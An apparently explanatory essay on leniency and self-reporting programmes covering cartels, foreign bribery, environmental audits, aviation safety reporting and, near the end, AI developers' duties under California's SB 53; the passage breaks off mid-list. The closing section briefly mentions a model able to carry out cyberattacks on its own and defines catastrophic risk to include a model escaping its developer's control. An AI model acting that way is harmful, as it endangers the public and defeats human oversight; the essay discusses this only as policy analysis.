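The number of cartels that authorities catch is weak evidence of how many exist. Convictions might rise because detection has improved or because there are more cartels. Spagnolo notes that a completely successful program would end with no convictions.

The pattern of discoveries over time is more informative. Suppose 10 cartels form each year and the authority finds a fifth of all existing cartels each year. The number of cartels settles at 50, with 10 discoveries a year. If leniency doubles the detection rate, discoveries rise to 20 a year, then fall back toward 10 as the number of hidden cartels falls to 25. Discoveries settle below 10 only if fewer new cartels form.

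*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009) applied a model of this kind to every federal cartel charge over a 20-year span that included the 1993 revision. Discoveries peaked after the revision and then fell, and the statistical tests were consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence. This is the best field evidence that the American program works, but it compares one country before and after the revision. The division also won much larger fines in the 1990s, which may have discouraged cartels too.

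Brenner's *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009) found no evidence that the 1996 European program made collusion harder. It used cases from 1990 to 2003, so it mostly covers years when a company could not predict how much its fine would be reduced. The two studies are therefore compatible, because automatic immunity may deter cartels even if an unpredictable reduction does not.

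In experiments, researchers can count the cartels that nobody reports. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Spagnolo and colleagues had participants compete as sellers over many rounds, with the option of discussing prices with their competitor at the risk of a fine. Fines alone made cartels rarer but raised prices in those that formed, because participants reported competitors who cheated on the agreement to punish them, even though they had to pay a fine too. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the remaining ones more stable, apparently because participants expected harsher punishment if they cheated. Prices fell only when the researchers offered rewards for reporting, which led participants to report cartels systematically.

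Other experiments also generally find that leniency reduces the number of cartels, but some find higher prices in those that remain, so customers could gain less than the drop in cartels suggests. Bigoni and colleagues found that excluding a cartel's ringleader from leniency, as American policy does, left deterrence unchanged and raised prices. Their participants risked only small sums, whereas American executives risk prison. Fear of prison could make executives quicker to confess, or more careful about whom they conspire with.

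### Are companies still coming forward?

Leniency applications in the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). They then recovered, and the OECD (2025) counted 383 applications across a wider group of countries in 2023, the most since 2016. In 2024 they fell again, by 20 percent. Based on the yearly changes the OECD reports, which exclude the United States, the 2024 total was about 37 percent below that of 2015.

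The two largest programs look healthier. The American division has not published its numbers, but its top cartel official, Manish Kumar, said that 2023 had the second-highest number of applications in a decade, according to JD Supra. In October 2024, Kumar said that applicants tended to find that another cartel member had already applied (Vasant and Hirst, 2024, *US, EU cartel enforcers seeing uptick in immunity applications*). Applications to the European Commission rose in 2024 for the fourth year in a row (A&O Shearman, *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024*). Two of the Commission's three cartel cases in 2025 began with leniency applications.

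More applications have not yet led to many more American prosecutions. Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) reports that the division filed 60 criminal cases in 2015, 9 in 2023 and 20 in 2024. *Conspiracy Theories Newsletter 2026 Edition* (Rider, 2026) reports that the division filed 24 percent more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and opened 100 investigations.

Private damages are a popular explanation for the long decline in leniency applications, but they are unlikely to be the only cause. A company with immunity from fines can still face lawsuits, and many countries have made such suits easier to bring. Competition Policy International (2022) notes that applications fell faster in several places that had recently introduced private damages suits. However, applications also fell sharply in the United States, where such suits were already well established.

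Other explanations concern the programs themselves. A new program may draw confessions from a backlog of old cartels, which can happen only once. The OECD also suggests that authorities may have relied so heavily on confessions that they neglected their own investigations, which would give companies less to fear from staying silent. In the first table, if the chance of detection drops from 20 to 5 percent, silence is worth $55 million to each company when both keep quiet, and the scanner maker would stay silent at up to a 52 percent chance of betrayal, instead of 44 percent. A company that sells worldwide may also have to confess to many authorities at once, each with its own demands.

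The hopeful explanation for the decline is that there are fewer cartels. PYMNTS's *The Decline in U.S. Criminal Antitrust Cases* cautiously favors this explanation for American companies, because foreign companies make up a much larger share of corporate defendants than they did a decade earlier. Deterring American companies would raise that share, but prosecutors could also raise it by concentrating on international cartels. The pandemic clearly contributed as well. Leniency applications fell by 46 percent in 2020, when authorities could carry out few surprise inspections.

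### Employees join the race

A company in a cartel also has to worry that its own employees will confess first. Since 1994, employees have been able to apply for leniency alone, and if one applies before the company does, her protection does not extend to it. Hammond gives the example of a secretary who has faxed draft price lists to a competitor for her boss. If the company learns of this and hesitates, the secretary or her boss may go to the prosecutors first. Few individuals apply, but Hammond thinks the threat leads more companies to apply.

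In July 2025 the division added to this threat by offering whistleblowers money. A person whose information leads to a fine or other recovery of at least $1 million may receive up to 30 percent of it, according to Weil's *A Million Reasons to Report*. The US Postal Service pays the awards, so the crime must have harmed its property or revenue (Whistleblower Network News' *Department of Justice Antitrust Division Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program*). The first award, $1 million in January 2026, was for a tip that led to a $3.28 million fine for EBLOCK, a company involved in rigging bids in an online auction of used cars. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that mailing documents about the scheme was enough of a link to the Postal Service, which suggests that tips about many other cartels could qualify.

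A division official called the response to the program a "frenzy" of new reports, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). One award does not show how many of these tips are good, or whether they will deter cartels. In theory, rewards should help. Spagnolo describes a model by Aubert, Kovacic and Rey in which rewards make collusion more expensive because the company must pay every informed employee to keep quiet. An employee who helped fix scanner prices could claim up to $30 million of a $100 million fine. But large rewards may tempt people to invent evidence, and whistleblowers often struggle to find work afterward.

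A tip also hurts a company that was planning to confess. Once the division has heard of the cartel from someone else, the company can no longer get Type A leniency, which protects its employees automatically. The department's general policy gives a company 120 days to report itself after an internal whistleblower complains, but the leniency policy has no such grace period.

### What the race requires

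Spagnolo attributes the strength of antitrust leniency to how cartels work. Members must coordinate prices and check for cheating, so each collects evidence against the others. Someone who breaks the law alone can make sure there are no witnesses. A race to confess therefore requires several offenders who can each prove the others' guilt and go to the authority without one another's consent. The first to confess must also get much better terms than the rest.

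A company that acts alone may still fear that an employee who knows what it did will report it, especially if the employee could earn a reward. Without that fear, immunity may not be enough to make the company confess. If the scanner maker in the first table had no partner who could report it, it would expect $40 million from staying silent and nothing from confessing, so it would stay silent.

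## Outside antitrust, do companies take the offer, and why do many stay silent?

Some companies that break the law alone still confess, even though no accomplice could report them first. In the mid-1970s, after the Watergate investigations showed that American companies kept secret funds for paying politicians, the SEC proposed an amnesty for companies that investigated and disclosed their own questionable payments. More than 400 came forward, including 100 of the Fortune 500, and admitted to over $300 million in illicit payments, according to Karpoff, Lee and Martin's *Foreign Bribery* (2017). Conditions were unusually favorable to disclosure, because Congress did not ban foreign bribery as such until the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, and companies could see that investigators were already looking.

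Today's programs are harder to judge, because nobody can count the companies that stay silent.

### Environmental violations

Environmental regulators know which plants they regulate and when they last inspected them, so researchers can compare plants that reported themselves with plants that did not. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) used a comprehensive data set to study self-reporting under the Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 audit policy. They found that plants were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, such as an inspection, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

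Both results fit the condition that a company confesses when the reduced sanction, r, is no more than the expected sanction, pF. A recent inspection makes detection seem more likely, which raises pF, and immunity lowers r. But inspectors return to the plants where they expect trouble, and those plants have more to report. A regulator therefore cannot use the comparison to estimate how many extra reports another hundred inspections would produce.

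In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) compared the violations companies disclosed with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement, and judged the typical disclosure to be relatively minor. Large companies used the policy more than small ones did, and they used it more for paperwork violations than for illegal emissions. Companies may hide their serious violations. Or an audit may turn up a missing form more easily than a leaking valve, in which case the companies reported most of what they found.

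Regulators also want to know whether a company that reports itself can be trusted with less supervision. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that had reported themselves. Those companies went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the paper concludes that they deserved the lighter treatment.

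The compliance result needs care, because a plant that is inspected less often will have fewer recorded violations even if nothing inside it has changed. The improvement in environmental performance is better evidence, but a plant that reports itself may already have been improving, for instance because it had just hired a competent manager. In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong effects among plants with clean records and none among plants with a history of violations, so a report was a useful signal about the plants regulators had the least reason to worry about.

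Companies that use the policy also promise to police themselves. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that Short found companies kept such promises only under certain conditions, and that monitoring them worked better than warning them. If so, a regulator that rewards companies for reporting by monitoring them less may undo some of the benefit.

### Did companies that reported bribes pay less?

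Research on bribery has mostly asked whether companies that reported themselves received lighter penalties than companies that were caught. The early findings were discouraging, and defense lawyers often repeated them. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Do Companies Benefit from Self-Disclosing FCPA Violations?* (2014) traces the pessimism to two studies. Bruce Hinchey compared penalties with bribe size in cases from 2002 to 2009 and found that self-reporting companies paid somewhat more per dollar of bribe. Choi and Davis, in a working paper, accounted for company size as well as bribe size and found slightly lower penalties for self-reporting companies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

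Neither result shows that reporting is worthless. Suppose a report halves the penalty. Companies report when their bribery is so widespread that someone is bound to talk, and they pay $30 million instead of $60 million. Companies with smaller schemes keep quiet, and the ones that get caught also pay $30 million. A researcher who compared the two groups would find no benefit from reporting.

Accounting for the size of the bribe solves only part of this problem. Choi and Davis (2014), in the published version of *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, found that sanctions in cases resolved from 2004 to 2011 were heavier when the bribery was more egregious and extensive. Those features are also the most likely to push a company into reporting. Other features, such as the strength of the evidence, rarely appear in public documents.

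The early data also left out the companies that had done best by reporting, because prosecutors hardly ever announced that they had declined to charge a company. If five of ten reporting companies pay nothing and the other five pay $30 million each, the average is $15 million, but a researcher who sees only the settlements will calculate $30 million.

Secretariat's *FCPA Enforcement Where the Bribery Actually Happened* (2026) describes the Luskin study, which covers 82 criminal bribery cases resolved between April 2016 and January 2025, including published declinations. About half of the companies had American parents and the rest had foreign ones. Choi and Davis had found heavier sanctions for foreign companies, but the Luskin study attributes such differences mainly to how often companies reported themselves and how often they had offended before. If that is right, reporting earned better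 treatment in those years.

*The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and the benefits of voluntary disclosure* is another analysis, which covers every case under the act and uses more control variables than earlier work. It found that reporting lowered the penalty only when the bribes were below a certain size. This may be because large bribes more often involve executives, and prosecutors long treated executives' involvement as a reason to withhold a declination.

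All of these studies compare companies that reported with companies that got caught. But a board deciding whether to report has to weigh reporting against staying silent, and most companies that stay silent may never get caught.

### The odds of getting caught

Many companies have evidently decided against reporting bribery, although *Incentivizing Corporate America to Eradicate Transnational Bribery* (2015) quotes the SEC's head of enforcement, who maintained that any company that does the calculation will see that it should report. In Treasury & Risk's *Many Firms Loath to Report Bribery* (2012), lawyers who had prosecuted or defended bribery cases estimated that only about a third of 150 pending criminal cases had begun with a voluntary report, and that hundreds of other companies were keeping bribes secret.

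Karpoff and colleagues tried to measure the detection probability, p, directly. They collected all 143 bribery actions that the Justice Department and the SEC had brought against publicly traded companies from 1978 to May 2013. They found that the punished companies were large, spent heavily on research, operated in many countries with corrupt governments and pursued new markets aggressively. They then examined 6,857 companies with foreign sales and classed a company as a probable bribe-payer if it matched the profile for at least five years in a row, the typical length of a bribery scheme. This method identified 1,567 companies, of which the authorities had punished 100, or 6.4 percent.

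The estimate depends on the assumption that companies resembling known bribe-payers also paid bribes. If half of the 1,467 unpunished companies were innocent, p would be 12 percent. The method identified 43 of 45 companies that the authorities charged after the study period, but this confirms only that it can identify the kind of company that gets caught. When Karpoff and colleagues varied their rules for classifying companies, most of their estimates fell between 4 and 8 percent.

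The figure probably overstates the risk for a company that plans to stay silent, because some of the 100 had turned themselves in. If a third of them had, as the lawyers' estimate suggests, the authorities caught 67 of about 1,534 silent companies, or 4.4 percent. The risk also changes with politics. In early 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in new investigations under the act, which made silence safer for as long as companies expected the pause to last.

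If the sanction is $100 million and p is 6.4 percent, a company would pay at most $6.4 million to confess. But the 6.4 percent is an average over all probable bribe-payers, including those whose head offices didn't know about the bribes. For a company that has already investigated a bribe, p is higher, perhaps much higher.

### Costs that no prosecutor can waive

So far the price of confessing has been r. A company that confesses also bears a collateral cost, C, which is everything it loses once the violation is known apart from the authority's own sanction. It pays r + C for certain. If it keeps quiet, it pays F + C, but only with probability p. Confessing is therefore worthwhile if

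r + C ≤ p(F + C).

The scanner maker again faces a sanction of $100 million and a 20 percent chance of detection. Without collateral costs, it would pay up to $20 million to confess. If C is $15 million, silence costs 20% × $115 million, or $23 million on average. Confessing costs $15 million plus any sanction, so the company will accept a sanction of at most $8 million. If C is $30 million, silence costs $26 million on average and confessing costs at least $30 million, so the company stays silent even if the authority offers full immunity.

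The condition can be rearranged as r ≤ pF − (1 − p)C. At a 20 percent chance of detection, each extra dollar of C takes 80 cents off the sanction a company will accept, because a silent company has an 80 percent chance of never paying that dollar. With full immunity r is zero, and the condition becomes

C ≤ pF/(1 − p).

| Chance of detection (p) | Largest C at which full immunity still works, if F is $100 million |
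|---|---|
| 6.4% | $6.8 million |
| 20% | $25 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 80% | $400 million |

When detection is unlikely, even a fairly small collateral cost makes immunity useless. The authority can then get reports only by raising p, raising F or lowering C.

In bribery cases, legal and accounting fees make up much of C, the cost of confessing. Karpoff and colleagues collected investigation and legal costs from the 48 companies that published them and estimated the rest. Among companies that faced no charge of accounting fraud, these costs averaged 1.41 percent of the company's market value. Fines, repaid profits and lawsuit settlements together averaged 1.06 percent. Even if confessing eliminated all of those penalties and settlements, it would be worthwhile only if p, the chance of being caught otherwise, were at least 1.41/(1.06 + 1.41), or 57 percent. That threshold is too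 high for a company that would have paid for a thorough investigation anyway, since it saves less by staying silent.

Private lawsuits matter less in bribery than in price-fixing. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act does not let a losing bidder sue, although members of Congress have proposed allowing it. Shareholders can sue if the share price falls on the news, and a company that has confessed will find it awkward to deny the facts. It may also lose legal privilege, which normally keeps its communications with its lawyers out of court. Prosecutors do not require a company to give up this privilege in return for credit, but if its lawyers hand over their interview notes to show good faith, most federal appeals courts will let private plaintiffs demand them too.

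American leniency does not bind other governments either. The country whose official took the bribe can prosecute, and so can the company's home country. Choi and Davis found that American sanctions were higher when foreign regulators were involved. For a long time few countries acted on such cases. Karpoff and colleagues cite an OECD count of 39 companies and other organizations that faced criminal sanctions for foreign bribery from 1999 through 2015 in all its member countries outside the United States. A multinational that discloses a bribe to American authorities today still has to consider the risk of prosecution in the other countries where it does business.

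The evidence suggests that bribery charges alone do not damage a company's reputation, though companies often say they fear this. Karpoff and colleagues added up the falls in share price on each day that brought news of a case, then subtracted the legal penalties and other direct costs. For companies charged only with bribery, this left no loss to attribute to reputation. Customers, suppliers and investors apparently kept dealing with them on much the same terms. Earlier researchers had found large reputational losses, but they had not separated out the 13 companies that were also charged with accounting fraud, which lost 19 percent of their value through damaged reputation. A board that suspects its accounts are false therefore has good reason to keep investigators away, even those looking into something else.

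Debarment, meaning exclusion from government contracts, can instead give companies a reason to confess. The condition above assumes that C is the same whether the company confesses or gets caught. Suppose instead that confessing costs the scanner maker $15 million in lawyers and lawsuits, while getting caught costs it $75 million because a conviction also shuts it out of public hospitals. Silence then costs 20% × $175 million, or $35 million on average, so the company will pay up to a further $20 million to confess, the same as if C did not exist. A declination is worth more to such a company than the fine it saves, but it doesn't fully protect against debarment. Federal agencies can debar a contractor without a conviction if they have enough evidence of misconduct, and a confession may supply it.

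In sanctions and export cases, the smaller discounts that civil agencies offer are enough only when p, the chance of detection, is high. For a 50 percent discount, like the one the Treasury Department's sanctions office gave Extreme Networks, p must be at least 50 percent, or 62 percent if the sanction is $100 million and C is $30 million. In both the Extreme and Bosch cases, people outside the company knew enough to suspect that something was wrong, so neither case is much evidence of whether an exporter would disclose a violation visible only in its own records.

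### The people who decide

A company's directors and senior executives decide whether it discloses, and some of them may have more to lose than the company does.

Suppose a head of sales let the scanner maker's bribes continue, and prosecutors would have a 50 percent chance of charging him once they knew the facts. If the company says nothing, prosecutors have a 20 percent chance of finding out, so his risk of being charged is 10 percent. Reporting raises that risk to 50 percent. Confessing might save the company tens of millions of dollars, but the savings would not shorten his prison sentence if he were convicted. Outside antitrust, a declination for the company does not protect him, and the company has to hand over the evidence against him to get it.

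In foreign bribery cases, prison was unlikely for most executives, but few people would accept a sizable risk of it for their employer's benefit. Searle Civil Justice Institute's *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2012) counted every bribery case that the Justice Department and the SEC had brought since the law took effect. The agencies charged at least one person in 80 percent of cases from 1978 through 2004, but in 48 percent from 2005 through 2011. The average number of people charged per case fell from about three to about one, though the total number charged rose slightly because the agencies brought many more cases. Karpoff and colleagues, whose data run to 2013, counted 31 people who had gone to prison, for an average of 15 months.

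A larger discount for the company does not help this executive. Angelucci and Han treat sanctions on the company and on the employee as separate instruments, and extend their model to employers that report their own staff. Prosecutors who want reports from companies with guilty executives have to either reduce the individual sanction, as antitrust leniency does, or make sure that someone else decides whether to report. A board can give that decision to directors who were not involved and who hire their own lawyers, but only if it learns of the problem in time, and the executive who would have to tell the board may be the one who approved the payments.

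Innocent executives can have reasons for delay too. A company faces the consequences of reporting at once, but those of silence may come years later or never. A chief executive who plans to retire in two years can leave the risk to a successor. A change of ownership is a good time to disclose, because the new managers did not commit the violation and can blame the old ones. EPA has separate terms for companies that buy a plant and find violations that began before the purchase.

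### When an employee can report first

A company that keeps a secret also has to trust everyone who knows it. Suppose five employees know about the scanner maker's bribe, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of going to the authorities. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so the chance of detection from this source alone is 41 percent. If a reward doubles each employee's chance of reporting to 20 percent, the chance of detection rises to 67 percent. With C at $30 million and F at $100 million, the most the company would pay to confess rises from about $23 million to about $57 million.

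American law has offered such rewards since 2010 for tips about securities violations, which include bribery by companies listed in the United States. A whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the authorities collect if the SEC's case brings in more than $1 million. For many people this would be more than they could earn in the rest of their careers.

The best-known evidence that paying whistleblowers produces more tips comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which studied fraud in general, using cases at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. Health-care companies bill the government for much of their work, so their employees can sue under the False Claims Act and keep a share of what the government recovers. Most employees in other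 industries could not. The industries also differ in other ways, and a clerk may recognize a false hospital bill more easily than a false balance sheet, but such differences probably don't explain all of a gap this large.

This evidence concerns tips rather than confessions by companies. Rewards for tips can lead companies to confess only if boards notice the higher risk of detection and still have time to act. An employee who expects a payment may go straight to the authorities without telling the compliance officer, which can cost the company its chance to report first. The Justice Department's 120-day rule partly addresses this problem, but it cannot help a company that learns of the bribe from prosecutors.

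An internal investigation increases the number of people who know about the misconduct. Once the compliance officer has spoken to the finance team, the regional office and two outside law firms, that number may have risen from five to thirty. Many of the lawyers cannot lawfully claim a reward, but the others can, so a company that has investigated has more reason to report. Rewards do little, however, when hardly anyone knows. If only one employee could report the scanner maker, and the reward raised his chance of doing so to 20 percent, p from this source would be 20 percent. With C at $30 million, the company would still refuse full immunity.

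## What does aviation gain by not punishing those who report?

Many companies keep their violations secret even when prosecutors offer leniency, but people who work in American aviation send NASA more than 10,000 reports of mistakes and hazards in a typical month. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, waives some penalties to encourage these reports, and so learns of dangers it might otherwise discover only through an accident.

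The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no way to warn everyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The FAA recognized that people would not trust an agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to run the system (AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*), which opened in April 1976.

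### From the cockpit to NASA

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude, and nobody is hurt. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens if she reports it:

1. She describes the event on a form and sends it to NASA. One strip of the form has her name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, it passes the report to the authorities with her name on it.
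3. Otherwise, NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her without keeping a copy. Analysts can contact her first if they need more detail.
4. The analysts delete anything else that could identify her or anyone she mentions.
5. NASA alerts whoever can fix the hazard and publishes selected reports in a public database.

The FAA cannot use her report against her, but it may hear about the climb from someone else, such as an air traffic controller. If it does, she can produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unqualified. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. She must have sent the report within ten days of the violation,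 or of when she should have known about it.

This arrangement removes the main deterrent to confessing. When the scanner maker reports a bribe, detection becomes certain and the company bears its collateral costs. The pilot's report does not change her chance of detection, and her employer and the public do not learn her name from NASA. If the FAA has a 20 percent chance of hearing about the climb and would suspend her for 60 days, she loses 12 days on average by staying silent. Reporting takes about half an hour. She therefore gains by reporting even when she will probably never be caught, which is when a company has least reason to confess.

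NASA has received over 2.3 million reports, including 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of that month's reports. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA expected up to 126,000 aviation reports a year. Airlines would forward 107,100 of them from their own reporting systems, so the volume depends heavily on employers. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or $24 per report.

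### Two programs that involve the employer

The FAA also runs two programs with companies, and in both it learns who made the mistake. Under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline or repair station reports its own violation. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report to a committee with one member each from the company, the FAA and, if there is one, the union.

| | NASA's reporting system | Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Aviation Safety Action Program |
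|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, usually aviation workers | The company | Employees of participating companies |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | 24 hours after detection | Flexible |
| What the FAA gives up | Fines and license suspensions | All action against the company | All action against the employee |
| Main exclusions | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, lack of qualification | Reckless or intentional violations, lack of qualification | Reckless or intentional violations, crimes, drugs, alcohol, falsification, acts outside work |

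A company must also stop the violation at once and agree with the FAA on a "comprehensive fix", including a later audit to check that it worked. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), the agency decides case by case whether to forgive a repeat violation. If it rejects a disclosure, it can generally use the whole report as evidence, a risk that the pilot who writes to NASA does not take.

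Employees face a smaller risk. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) lets the agency use a full report as evidence if the report involves crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification. If the committee excludes a report for another reason, such as recklessness, the FAA gets only basic facts, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, and must investigate the rest. An employee whose report the committee accepts may have to complete extra training, and loses the protection if she doesn't.

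An employee's report may also reveal a violation by her company. The company can still make a voluntary disclosure, even though the FAA already knows about the violation. The Justice Department makes a similar exception for companies that report soon after an internal whistleblower. But the department will also forgive deliberate crimes, while neither FAA program would cover an offense like the scanner maker's bribe.

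### Southwest Airlines

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later required airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks. On March 14, 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed some of these inspections and told the FAA the next day. The responsible FAA inspector should have made sure the airline grounded the 46 affected aircraft. Instead, he encouraged Southwest to file a voluntary disclosure, which would spare it any penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on March 19.

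Southwest said it was now complying, but the planes were still flying. In the eight days after the airline first told the FAA, they made 1,451 flights with about 145,000 passengers, according to the Transportation Department Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008). When Southwest finally inspected the planes, it found cracks in five.

Two other FAA inspectors exposed the case. One had been raising concerns about Southwest's compliance since 2003. After an anonymous complaint against him, which nobody substantiated, the FAA removed him from his oversight duties for five months. It only transferred the inspector who had let the planes fly. Southwest's manager for both safety directives and voluntary disclosures had worked for that inspector at the FAA. He had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the agency.

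FAA reviewers knew by April 2007 that the inspector had been complicit, but the agency took no enforcement action until November. In March 2008, a month after a congressional committee asked for an investigation, the FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million for 59,791 flights without the required inspections. It settled for $7.5 million in 2009, with another $7.5 million due if Southwest failed to make 13 safety improvements (AviationPros). The $7.5 million fine came to about $125 per flight, and ABC13 reported that it was the FAA's second-largest against an airline.

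The voluntary disclosure alerted the FAA to the missed inspections within a day, so in that respect the program worked. But the FAA then failed to insist on a remedy. It had also accepted earlier disclosures of similar violations without making sure that Southwest had fixed the cause, and it had not reviewed the airline's system for following safety directives since 1999. Toffel and Short found that environmental regulators could safely relax their supervision of companies that reported themselves, but the FAA was lenient toward a company that kept repeating its violations.

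After the scandal, the FAA required a senior manager to approve each disclosure and its closure, but this didn't solve the problem. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014) examined 110 disclosures and found that 42 lacked enough information to show that the fix was in place and working. At one major airline, a new FAA inspector accepted three disclosures of flights with too few flight attendants before realizing that the agency had already accepted nine similar ones.

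The employees' program had its own problems. In 2006 a mechanic in El Paso died while checking a running engine for an oil leak. The two pilots running the engine reported the accident within a day, and the committee accepted it into the program, so they received only warning letters. The FAA's member of the committee had once flown for the pilots' airline. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) objected that the program is meant to reveal hidden hazards, whereas investigators look into every fatal accident anyway. It also found that some committees treated the program as an amnesty.

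Many pilots thought the reporting program was too harsh. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair, Delta and US Airways left it, temporarily or permanently, because they disagreed with how the airlines had treated people who reported. Their union said many pilots saw even extra training as punishment. An airline that wants reports therefore has to correct mistakes without making employees feel punished for admitting them.

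### Do the reports prevent accidents?

NASA credits the reports with contributing to several safety measures, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activities during critical parts of a flight. But it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". The evidence is mostly cases like the sterile cockpit rule, in which reports drew attention to a hazard and someone acted on it.

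Serious accidents are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison to show whether a reporting program works. Broderick notes in *Daily Memo* that the airline industry had eight fatal accidents worldwide in 2025. If eight were the long-run average, the yearly count could still vary by chance from about 3 to 14. It would take decades of data to detect the effect of a program that prevented one in five accidents, and aircraft, navigation and training also improve over that time.

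Researchers also lack a comparison group. Anyone in American aviation can report to NASA, and 98 percent of large airlines had used the disclosure program by 2014. The airlines that don't use the program are too few, and probably too unusual, to show what would happen without it.

The number of reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's Aviation Safety Action Program for charter operators received 210 reports in January 2025 but only 146 in June, while violations fell from six to none. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offers several explanations, including better weather, safer flying and less willingness to report. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thinks the last of these may be more likely because reports to NASA stayed high. Communication problems also became less common after a midair collision in Washington in January 2025, but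 this improvement is ambiguous because the whole industry was paying closer attention to them by then (Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review*).

Confidentiality encourages people to report but makes the programs harder to evaluate. In the 2009 audit, the inspector general could not get the airlines' data on employee reports. The FAA did have summaries, which showed the same problems and proposed remedies quarter after quarter, so at least some reports were not leading to effective fixes.

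### What other industries can copy

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare incident reporting in nine American industries: aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They chose industries with well-developed reporting and did not weigh costs against benefits, so their comparison is better evidence of which practices are common than of why reporting succeeds.

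The most general lesson is to separate learning from punishment. Few reporting systems do both well, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. Most industries therefore have several systems. Regulators usually require companies to report serious harm and can act on those reports, while voluntary systems collect near misses, often through an agency with no power to punish. Near misses are worth collecting because they are common. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm.

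Legal protection and clear definitions also seem useful outside aviation. In a survey of health-care providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Vague or narrow definitions let companies avoid reporting even when it is mandatory. For example, some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key.

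An independent recipient for reports is not enough by itself. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and also hired NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. NASA expects about 4,000 rail reports a year, compared with 126,000 from aviation. Wei and Heim attribute part of the difference to the FAA's early efforts to involve industry in designing its system.

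Aviation had other advantages. Small mistakes happen every day, so the system receives a steady supply of reports in which nobody was hurt. The FAA was already an established regulator, and its offer to waive penalties was valuable because the penalties were credible. Most reports come from individuals who have little to gain from silence. A pilot who climbs too high earns nothing from the mistake, and she may be on board the next time someone makes it. The technician who set a scanner's dose too high is in much the same position, whereas the sales manager who approved the bribe acted deliberately and won his company a contract.

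## What must AI developers report today, and what can they be punished for?

The FAA can reward a pilot for reporting her mistake because the agency could otherwise suspend her license for breaking a rule. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model has usually broken no rule. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself (Fortune, 2026). Training such a model is not in itself an offense under American law, so no authority had a punishment to waive.

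Developers can still commit offenses in how they handle a model, by missing a required report, misleading the public about a risk or breaking a legally binding safety promise. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue tests a new model and finds that it can break into a power company's network without human help, and nobody outside the company knows this.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

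The act centers on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

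Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

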